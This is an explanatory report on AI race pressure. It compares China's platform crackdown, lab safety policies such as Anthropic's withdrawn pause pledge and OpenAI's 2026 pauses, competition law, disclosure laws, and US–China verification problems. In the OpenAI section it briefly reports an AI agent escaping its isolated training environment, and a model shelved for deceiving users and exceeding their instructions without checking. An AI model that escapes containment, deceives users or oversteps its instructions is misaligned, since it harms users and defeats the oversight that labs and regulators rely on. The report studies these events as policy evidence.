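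Seng (2026), in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, draws a different conclusion from the same contracts. He argues that because nearly every large AI company is on the Pentagon's list, mutual dependence is shifting power from the state to a handful of companies. The seven months it took to remove Claude and the presence of OpenAI employees in military commands partly support his argument. The Pentagon does depend on the American AI industry as a whole, but the companies could use that dependence only if they acted together, which they did not do in February.

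The department wants frontier AI because of rivalry with foreign powers, but it could reject Anthropic's terms because American labs compete with one another. Hegseth needed only a capable competitor to accept wording that Anthropic would not, and by May several had done so. If every lab had insisted on Anthropic's terms, the department would have had to accept them, make do with weaker models or try to force a company to supply it.

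## What does China's 2020–2022 platform crackdown show?

In April 2021, China's market regulator fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). Alibaba had 60 days to appeal, but Jurist's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021) reports that it accepted the fine by the next day and promised to comply better. By contrast, Anthropic went to court when the US government labeled it a supply chain risk, and won one of its two cases.

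The fine was one episode in a campaign against China's platform companies, which run online marketplaces, payment apps, delivery services and ride-hailing. The campaign shows how severely the party-state can act against private technology companies, some of which also develop AI. But officials were worried about debt, monopoly, data and inequality, not about dangerous AI, so the campaign is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would slow down an AI lab.

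### From Ant Group to video games

The first target was Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which runs the payment app Alipay. Ant also arranged small consumer loans. Banks provided most of the money and bore the risk of default, while Ant kept a large share of the interest. In late October 2020, Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. On November 2, regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would make lenders like Ant put up at least 30% of the money for loans made jointly with banks (Angela Zhang, *Agility Over Stability*, 2021).

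The next day, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share offering, two days before trading was due to start. The $35 billion offering would have been the largest in the world, according to Fortune (2020). The exchange's one-paragraph *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and the changing rules, and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing".

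| Start of action | Target | What the authorities did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Ant Group | Stopped its listing and made it restructure | 7.1 billion yuan ($984 million), in 2023 |
| December 2020 | Alibaba | Investigated it for punishing merchants who also sold on rival sites | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), in April 2021 |
| April 2021 | Meituan (food delivery) | Investigated it for similar conduct | 3.4 billion yuan (about $530 million), in October 2021 |
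| July 2021 | Didi (ride-hailing) | Investigated its data security two days after it listed in New York | $1.2 billion, in 2022 |
| July 2021 | Tutoring companies | Banned them from making a profit by teaching school subjects | None |
| August 2021 | Video game companies | Limited under-18s to three hours of online games in a normal week | None |

The two measures without a fine show the state's power best. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but the tutoring ban ended an industry's main business. Shares in two of the industry's largest companies, TAL and New Oriental, fell by 50% to 70% in one day, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Donnamu Unnido Deonjyeotda' US-Listed Chinese Companies' Market Cap Evaporates*.

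### Why courts and shareholders did not stop it

The regulators mostly used ordinary legal powers, but very quickly. China's antitrust law allows a fine of up to 10% of a company's sales in the previous year, and Alibaba paid 4%. The regulator also gave Alibaba an "administrative instruction" on how to behave, which according to Mondaq was the first in a Chinese antitrust case. The investigation took less than four months, while large antitrust cases could previously take years.

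Officials could also act before they had proved anything. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had advised Didi to check its data security before listing abroad. Didi listed in New York anyway, so the regulator announced an investigation and ordered app stores to remove its app. Before the end of the year, Didi said it would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

Chinese companies can in principle challenge such decisions in court, but Zhang explains that few do because lawsuits are costly and regulators have so much power over a company's future. Companies usually cooperate and adjust their plans to the party's new priorities. In April 2021, regulators told 34 technology companies to stop exclusionary practices within a month, and all of them publicly promised to comply. Two months later, a US federal judge threw out two antitrust cases against Facebook.

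Shareholders had even less influence. China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, so foreigners usually buy shares in an offshore company that has a contractual claim to the Chinese company's profits. Foreign owners were in a weak position to object because Chinese courts might not enforce these contracts. Companies had also sought investors with political connections, partly for protection, but such investors did not save Ant's listing.

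State funds also bought very small stakes, known as golden shares, in units of some social media companies. These stakes came with a board seat and could let the state's representative veto a merger or a listing. Zhang told The Wire China that the representatives mainly oversee content and that she would not overstate their power.

### The cost to investors and new companies

China's 176 listed internet companies lost more than 5 trillion yuan ($781 billion) in market value in the third quarter of 2021, a fall of over 27%, according to Caixin's *Record $781 Billion Wiped Off Chinese Internet Companies’ Market Value* (2021). Alibaba lost more than $600 billion in market value between the halt to Ant's listing and July 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that Ant, which investors had valued at $280 billion in 2020, valued itself at $78.5 billion at that time.

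Not all of this was due to the crackdown, since the economy was also weakening. Event studies give a narrower estimate. One on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found that the antitrust case reduced Alibaba's share price by 8.6% to 18.2% after adjustment for the wider market. Researchers at CityU, a university in Hong Kong, found that Alibaba's shares fell about 15% relative to the market index, while its competitors' shares rose. The rise in competitors' shares suggests that investors at first expected an ordinary antitrust case that would send business to Alibaba's rivals. By the summer, however, they were selling shares across the whole sector.

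Rong, Sokol and colleagues conducted the best study of new companies, which they summarize in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. It covers 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022. Large platforms had been active in 41 of them before February 2021, when China introduced antitrust guidelines for platforms. The researchers measured how much more these 41 industries changed than the other 127, which removes the effect of anything that hit all industries equally, such as a general slowdown.

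In the 41 industries, the monthly number of venture investments fell by 22.66% relative to the comparison group, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding. Investors no longer knew which kinds of business the government would tolerate, though antitrust rules should in theory make room for start-ups. Founders who still started companies tended to avoid business models like those of the big platforms.

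These figures may overstate the total loss of investment. If an investor moved money from a delivery app to a chip company, the first group lost a deal and the second gained one, so the gap between them grew by two deals. Zhang says in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the crackdown led private and state investors to concentrate on "hard tech". Restraining consumer internet companies may therefore have sped up the development of industries the party considered more important. Lockdowns could also distort the comparison, because they affected ride-hailing and factory software differently.

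### Why Beijing let up

The Chinese economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 but only 3.1% in 2022, according to Singer and Sheehan. Property investment fell by 10%, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. People had also protested against pandemic lockdowns in late 2022. Officials now needed private companies to hire and invest.

On July 7, 2023, China's central bank closed the Ant case by fining the company 7.1 billion yuan. It also fined Tencent's payment business almost 3 billion yuan. Zhu and Xu (2023), in *China ends Ant Group's regulatory revamp with nearly $1 billion fine*, report that the bank would now focus on rules for the whole industry rather than on particular companies. Alibaba's shares rose 9% in New York. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, note that Ant had earned more than the fine in a single quarter.

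But Ant did not get its old position back. Ma, who had controlled more than half of the votes, kept about 6%, and Ant had to accept rules and capital requirements similar to those for banks. Chen and Liu quote the economist Martin Chorzempa, who called the result "the permanent installation of a much higher regulatory barrier". Many of the campaign's rules remained after it ended.

Officials had also become more cautious. In December 2023 the games regulator published draft rules that were mostly familiar to lawyers in the industry, but investors sold heavily. Zhang thinks any agency now has to be extremely careful as a result. Shareholders had been unable to stop the crackdown, but because they remembered it, another one would set off heavier selling.

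Ma was also among the entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who met Xi Jinping in February 2025. The invitation signaled to officials throughout the country that the party supported private technology companies again, but it was no legal guarantee against another reversal.

### Two explanations of the swings

Angela Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire* presents her explanation, which HKU Law's *New book by Angela Zhang* (2024) describes as a "dynamic pyramid model" of Chinese regulation. The model's three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

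Chinese regulators answer to the leadership, not to voters or courts. While the leadership favors an industry, a regulator who interferes with it risks seeming disloyal, so problems build up and the leadership hears little about them. When a crisis threatens, the leadership demands action, and every agency wants to prove its loyalty and take authority from the others. Neither the courts nor the companies restrain them. In her 2021 paper, Zhang compares this to a controller that can only switch abruptly between two states, like a heater that is either off or at full power. The system is fragile because each swing damages investors' confidence, so they overreact to the next bad news.

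Ant fits this account fairly well. The central bank had wanted stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018, because it would have to rescue the financial system if they failed. Ant called itself a technology company even though it earned almost 90% of its revenue from financial services, and it moved quickly toward a listing. Zhang therefore rejects the idea that the crackdown was simply an attack on private business or a punishment for Ma's speech. Still, the speech may well explain why regulators acted that week. The case for stricter lending rules also does not explain why the campaign spread to tutoring and games.

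Singer and Sheehan offer a simpler explanation. China's leaders tighten control when they feel that the country is technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2020 and 2021, Chinese companies led the world market for facial recognition, so leaders thought the country could withstand a crackdown. They changed their minds when ChatGPT came out and the economy slowed.

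Both explanations fit the events, but there has been only one full cycle since 2017, and two theories can easily fit one cycle. Zhang expects regulators to be lenient toward AI companies until something goes badly wrong. Singer and Sheehan's account gives no clear forecast, because its two conditions have pointed in different directions since DeepSeek-R1, with Chinese AI strong and the economy weak.

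### Lighter rules for AI

China's rules on generative AI have followed Zhang's pattern so far. The April 2023 draft required companies to make an impossible guarantee about their training data. The final version, which took effect on August 15, 2023, instead requires them to take effective measures to improve the data, and a company can show that it has done this.

The final rules also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public, so they let a lab train a very powerful model and use it internally without a license. Before launching a public service that could influence public opinion, a developer must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls China the first country to require a license of this kind.

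The Chinese state can stop an AI release, whereas the US government generally has no standing rule that lets it do so. But Chinese inspectors mainly check how a model answers politically sensitive questions, and they have approved services at an increasing rate. Eleven companies got permission within two weeks of the rules taking effect. Developers filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have become less worried about chatbots. A chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one user at a time, whereas a forbidden post on social media can spread to millions of people.

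Zhang argues that the rules do little to protect the public and serve mostly to show the industry that the government supports it. The government plans AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own projects. American export controls gave it another reason to be lenient. This race pressure from a rival state reaches Chinese labs as lighter regulation rather than as an order to hurry.

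The rules have also shielded Chinese labs from foreign competition. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT through their apps, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbots from its Chinese app store. The authorities probably wanted political control, but the restrictions also made it hard for OpenAI to compete for Chinese users.

### The Manus order

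Beijing has intervened against AI companies in other ways since 2025. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees faced travel limits, reportedly because they knew things that might count as state secrets. These measures keep people and knowledge in China, but they don't require DeepSeek to test its models more carefully.

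The most forceful intervention concerned Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the relocation got around American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

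Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. In spring 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On August 11 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of their data from the months under Meta (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The state-run China Daily called this a rare reversal of a prominent cross-border technology deal (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

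The order applied even though the buyer was American and the company had already left China, so moving abroad evidently does not free a Chinese founder from the party-state. But the order restrained the sale of an AI company and left AI development alone. Beijing kept talent and technology from an American competitor, as a government in a race would. The order may also make founders and investors less eager to start or fund such companies in China, since they can no longer count on selling them to an American buyer.

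### Would the party slow down AI itself?

The crackdown leaves little doubt that the party can restrain China's technology companies. AI labs depend on the state at least as much as Ant did, because they need permission to release public services and to buy advanced foreign chips. If the leadership wanted Alibaba or DeepSeek to delay a model, it could probably arrange that within days.

Beijing's willingness to slow AI for safety is much less certain. The companies that suffered most from the crackdown sold loans, lessons, rides and takeout meals, while chip makers and other hard tech companies gained investors. According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders thought at the time that strict rules would not hold AI back, so they were not knowingly giving up speed for safety. When ChatGPT showed that China was behind, they relaxed the rules. Beijing has since slowed China's AI labs by limiting imports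 of Nvidia chips, but it did so to make China more self-reliant.

Strategic importance does not always protect an industry in China. The government once favored the platforms too. In 2015 it adopted "Internet Plus", a plan first proposed by Tencent's founder to spread internet technology through the economy, and for five years regulators mostly left the companies alone. Then the party decided that the companies had become a danger. It could decide the same about AI, although platforms were never as central to the rivalry with the United States.

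Jobs are one possible reason. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes a sharp rise over the past two years in fear that AI will cause unemployment, among ordinary people and apparently among senior officials. The party also worries about the public's fear itself. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, writes that Chinese regulators have tended to step in when a particular use of AI began to cause concrete social problems. If they treat jobs the same way, they may restrict how employers use AI and leave the labs' training runs alone.

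An accident might have a larger effect. Angela Zhang warns that today's leniency could lead to a crisis, and the platform crackdown suggests that regulators would then respond quickly and severely, though only after the harm was done. They removed Didi's app from stores with a single order, but they could not recall an open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded.

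## Can commercial race pressure be restrained?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before having to pause. Six months later OpenAI, which has the same competitors, paused some of its training for safety reasons, and in September it canceled the release of a new model. Both companies now want rules that would bind their rivals too.

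### A promise that depended on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company in advance to putting stricter safeguards in place before going further if a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Safety work became a condition of the next launch, so even people in a hurry had a reason to finish it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

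The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise to pause with plans and recommendations. The company's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

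Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a separate announcement. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were weak evidence for asking other companies or governments to act. The US government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organization RAND had found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause.

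Developers had for years been widening the exceptions that let them loosen their safety commitments in response to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025, though it promised to announce any change made under it. These clauses are riskier when several labs have them, because one careless lab can release all the others from their commitments.

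Version 3.0 still contains a conditional promise to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of large, top research teams. Anthropic would delay such a model if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors had strong safeguards that its own did not yet match. The policy requires no delay in the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most pressure in that same situation. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

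Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that withdrawing the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly, but argues that people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Mowshowitz also expects other labs to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that Anthropic has endorsed the logic of racing.

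Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favorably. They think it would have been worse for Anthropic to leave in place a promise it would not honor. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, though it still mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also say that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

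Anthropic said that the safeguards it had needed so far had been a reasonable burden. Its decision is therefore evidence of how it expected competition to affect a careful lab, rather than of effects that had already occurred.

### The models that OpenAI held back

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that, without regulation, no AI company can slow down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's behavior since August 2026 partially tests that claim.

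On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its own framework then required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. New monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

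OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again that month, after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI gave up a model that observers had expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because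 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

OpenAI released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2, on November 17, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. Its sales barely grew in the meantime. No one can know whether GPT-6.1 would have changed that, but a lab that spends as heavily as OpenAI has good reason to care about a delay of a few weeks.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to cancel the release. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and releasing it could have embarrassed the company at an awkward time. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The August pause is better evidence of restraint because it affected training, which customers don't see.

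Even so, the decision remained OpenAI's. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Leaders under more financial pressure might decide differently.

### What competition law allows

Labs could share the burden of a pause by agreeing to pause together, but this might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by whether their benefits to competition outweigh the harm. But they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without weighing the benefits, and a joint decision to hold back AI models looks much like an agreement of this kind.

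*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* applies this law to a scheme proposed by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If one lab's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, that lab and its competitors would pause work on similar models until they had adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on how the labs come to pause.

| Arrangement | Do labs commit themselves to each other? | Risk under US competition law |
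|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | No | Low |
| Labs sign a contract to pause | Yes | High |
| Labs separately hire the same auditor and promise to pause when any lab's model fails | Indirectly | Uncertain |
| A law requires them to pause | No | None |

A safety motive might not protect labs from antitrust law. If labs agreed not to undercut each other's prices so that all could afford safety research, a court could treat the agreement as ordinary price fixing. Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it could violate antitrust law once the two companies agreed on terms. Labs can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, but state attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

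In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. Fear of a lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating even where the law allows it. A lab that doesn't want to slow down can also use that fear as an excuse.

Existing cooperation between AI developers does not restrict when they release models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has published few details. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes work at the Forum on how attackers might misuse AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. This kind of cooperation can reduce the time and money that precautions take, which makes a lab in a race more likely to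 keep them.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further by proposing that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. One possible measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored the limit. A private agreement to cap what companies develop would also resemble the riskiest arrangement in the table, so the idea probably needs legal backing.

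### Laws that mostly require disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws specifically about frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI and sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
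| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Usually 3% of worldwide annual revenue |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | Yes |

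The two American laws mainly require disclosure. They make it harder for a lab to cut safety work unnoticed, and they let employees and journalists compare its conduct with what it has disclosed. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would not make it delay a model.

Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it could abandon its promise to pause without changing the document that the laws require.

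New York nearly enacted a stronger law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

The European law gives labs more reason to be careful. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current pace of sales, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, a company could release a model elsewhere first and in Europe later. Axios reports that the European Parliament also agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay its AI rules. The delay mainly affects AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, and frontier labs' duties remain in force.

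The clearest delays of 2026 came from OpenAI's own rules and a government request, not from any of these laws. In June, the Trump administration asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for mandatory safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a requirement found in neither state law.

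### Washington and the states

Federal attempts to override (preempt) state AI laws could weaken even the disclosure rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of litigation may discourage other states from passing their own.

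The labs also want a single federal standard, though OpenAI and Anthropic have come to accept similar laws in several large states as a substitute. They accept these laws partly because disclosure is such a small burden, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept a law that could stop them from releasing a model.

A federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is a better guide to what the company would accept. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require the companies' outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would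 also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The bill also looks weaker than Anthropic's recommendations in February. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that outside bodies should probably decide whether a developer's arguments for safety are adequate. Under the leaked bill, a lab could go ahead unless the government proved an emergency. A company may ask Congress for less than it wants because it thinks a modest bill can pass, but this bill would also have suited a lab that wanted to keep control of its release dates.

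The November elections improved the prospects for a stronger law because Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. WilmerHale, an American law firm, expects hearings and subpoenas in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. These don't require a signature and could at least reveal how labs make release decisions.

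### Lawsuits, insurers and shareholders

Liability can restrain race pressure without anyone's permission, because a lab that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to weigh that cost against the benefit of an early release. Lawsuits have already changed some AI products. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about a week later the company announced parental controls. Character.AI, a chatbot company that faced similar lawsuits, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that autumn.

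These cases involved identifiable victims and records of what the chatbot wrote. After a large cyberattack, victims might never find out which model the attackers used. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything a lab owns. Liability is therefore better at making labs fix a known fault in a product than at making them delay a model whose dangers are still uncertain.

Insurance could help restrain the race if insurers charged careless labs more, but some insurers are withdrawing coverage instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes such harm has no reason to inspect a lab's precautions.

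Investors show little sign of rewarding restraint. Anthropic raised money easily in May, three months after it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI shelved a model in September and was still well short of its fundraising target in November. Investors had other reasons in both cases, mainly that the two companies were growing at very different rates. But if they had cared much about safety commitments, Anthropic should have found it harder to raise money after weakening its own.

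### A common rule and the border

A lab that pauses alone for a month loses a month of progress and may lose customers to a competitor. If all labs pause, each still loses the month but keeps its position. In Gan's model, the contest for the lead is the main obstacle to a delay, which explains why a company might vote for a rule that it would never follow alone.

A common rule would cost labs money. Anthropic, for example, has to pay for compute whether or not it has a new model to sell. The rule would also help some labs more than others, since a limit on capability lets followers catch up with the leader. OpenAI proposed its limits less than two weeks after releasing GPT-6.2, which many customers disliked, so a limit might have held back its rivals more than itself. But this kind of self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already calling for a slower race on September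 9, when GPT-6 Astra had just impressed customers (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Other labs may not want any common rule. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed even voluntary reviews, so a rule that covered xAI and Meta would probably have to be a law.

The main objection is that an American law does not apply abroad. This is truer of rules about training than of rules about sales. California or the European Union can set conditions for a Chinese company that sells its models in their markets, but neither can inspect a training run in Hangzhou.

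How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. A two-week pause like OpenAI's would use up less than a tenth of the roughly half-year lead American labs had in mid-2026. American labs could therefore accept short delays under a national law without falling behind China. They would probably lose the lead if they paused for a year or more, unless China slowed down too. For this reason, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules, but only governments can agree to do this.

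## Can governments restrain a race that they are pushing themselves?

A government can make rules for companies and punish violations, but no higher authority can do this to the United States and China, so they can restrain each other only by agreement. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. An American official also reported a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this requires either country to slow its AI development.

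### A promise that nobody can enforce

Washington and Beijing may each prefer a joint pause in their largest training runs to a joint race. But if both promised to pause, each could gain more by continuing in secret while the other kept its word, so neither could trust the other to comply. This is a commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon named in 1995 as one reason why states fight wars that both would rather avoid.

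A simple calculation shows when the promise would hold. Suppose that a country gains g for each month it cheats and that the other side takes T months to notice. The pause then collapses, which costs the cheater v. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

v > gT.

Inspections shorten T but don't change g or v. g is enormous for a government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world, and v is small for a government that sees little danger in AI. Washington and Beijing therefore each have to judge what the other believes about AI, which inspectors can't check.

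A pause could fail even if both sides kept to it. A shared limit on capability lets the country that is behind catch up, so the American lead might be gone by the time the agreement expired, and China would then have less reason to renew it. American officials who foresee this may refuse to sign even if they trust China to comply.

Inspections also don't keep the country that asked for them in an agreement. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits on its program.

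### What inspectors could see

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check. Frontier training takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make, and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the size China plans to build, needs about 100 megawatts if each chip and its cooling use a kilowatt. Satellites can spot a site like that, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

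Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips, take their snapshots and repeat parts of the training to check whether the recorded training produced those snapshots. They would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

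Such a system would need the cooperation of every major chipmaker. That was easier to imagine when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market. Washington would now have to trust software on chips that Huawei designed. Export controls meant to slow China helped bring this about, and may have made a later agreement harder to verify. Inspectors with access to a lab's chips might also steal its models.

This kind of check would miss better algorithms and training runs too small to count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could agree on how many chips each has and still disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues also say that very advanced AI might help monitor agreements, but a pause might be most useful before such AI exists.

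Even imperfect checks would help if they caught cheating quickly. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and it progresses fastest at the start. If the follower cheated for two months, it would gain between one and two months on the leader. A leader that discovered the cheating at that point could start again with most of its lead intact.

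### Who can stop each government

In the United States, several institutions can stop the government from either pushing or restraining the race. Congress can pass a safety law or refuse to fund a program. Courts can overturn an order, as one judge did in Anthropic's case, although another court let a similar order stand. Voters have just given Democrats control of Congress. The government could also restrain the race without a new law by changing its purchasing rules, for example to buy only from labs that test their models in a certain way, but the Defense Department has so far used those rules to demand fewer limits.

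In China, the party leadership decides whether to restrain the labs. Companies can lobby, and in 2023 they helped soften the draft rules on generative AI, but no court or opposition party can overrule the leaders. Nobody outside the party could stop the leaders from restraining the labs or force them to do it.

Concentrated authority lets China's government restrain companies faster, as the crackdown on Ant Group showed. But the difference from the US is smaller than it looks, because an American president can also act quickly without Congress. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to release one of its own in stages.

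It is less clear that restraint lasts longer in a democracy. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A law is much harder to undo, but Congress has not passed one that can stop a frontier model. China's leaders can reverse themselves as easily as they act, yet many rules from the platform crackdown are still in force. Xi Jinping also has no term limit, while Trump must leave office in January 2029. Beijing may reasonably wonder whether the next president will keep Trump's promises, particularly if the Senate has not approved them as a treaty, which takes a two-thirds vote.

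Washington has a different reason for doubt, which is that outsiders can learn much less about a secret Chinese program than about an American one, because the party controls the courts and the press. An American lab that broke an agreement would risk exposure by its employees, by reporters or in a lawsuit. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contracts through a lawsuit, and Anthropic had to disclose its compute commitments before it sold shares. Foreign governments can read all of this. China's concentrated authority makes it easier to believe that Beijing could hold its labs to an agreement, but harder to confirm that it has done so.

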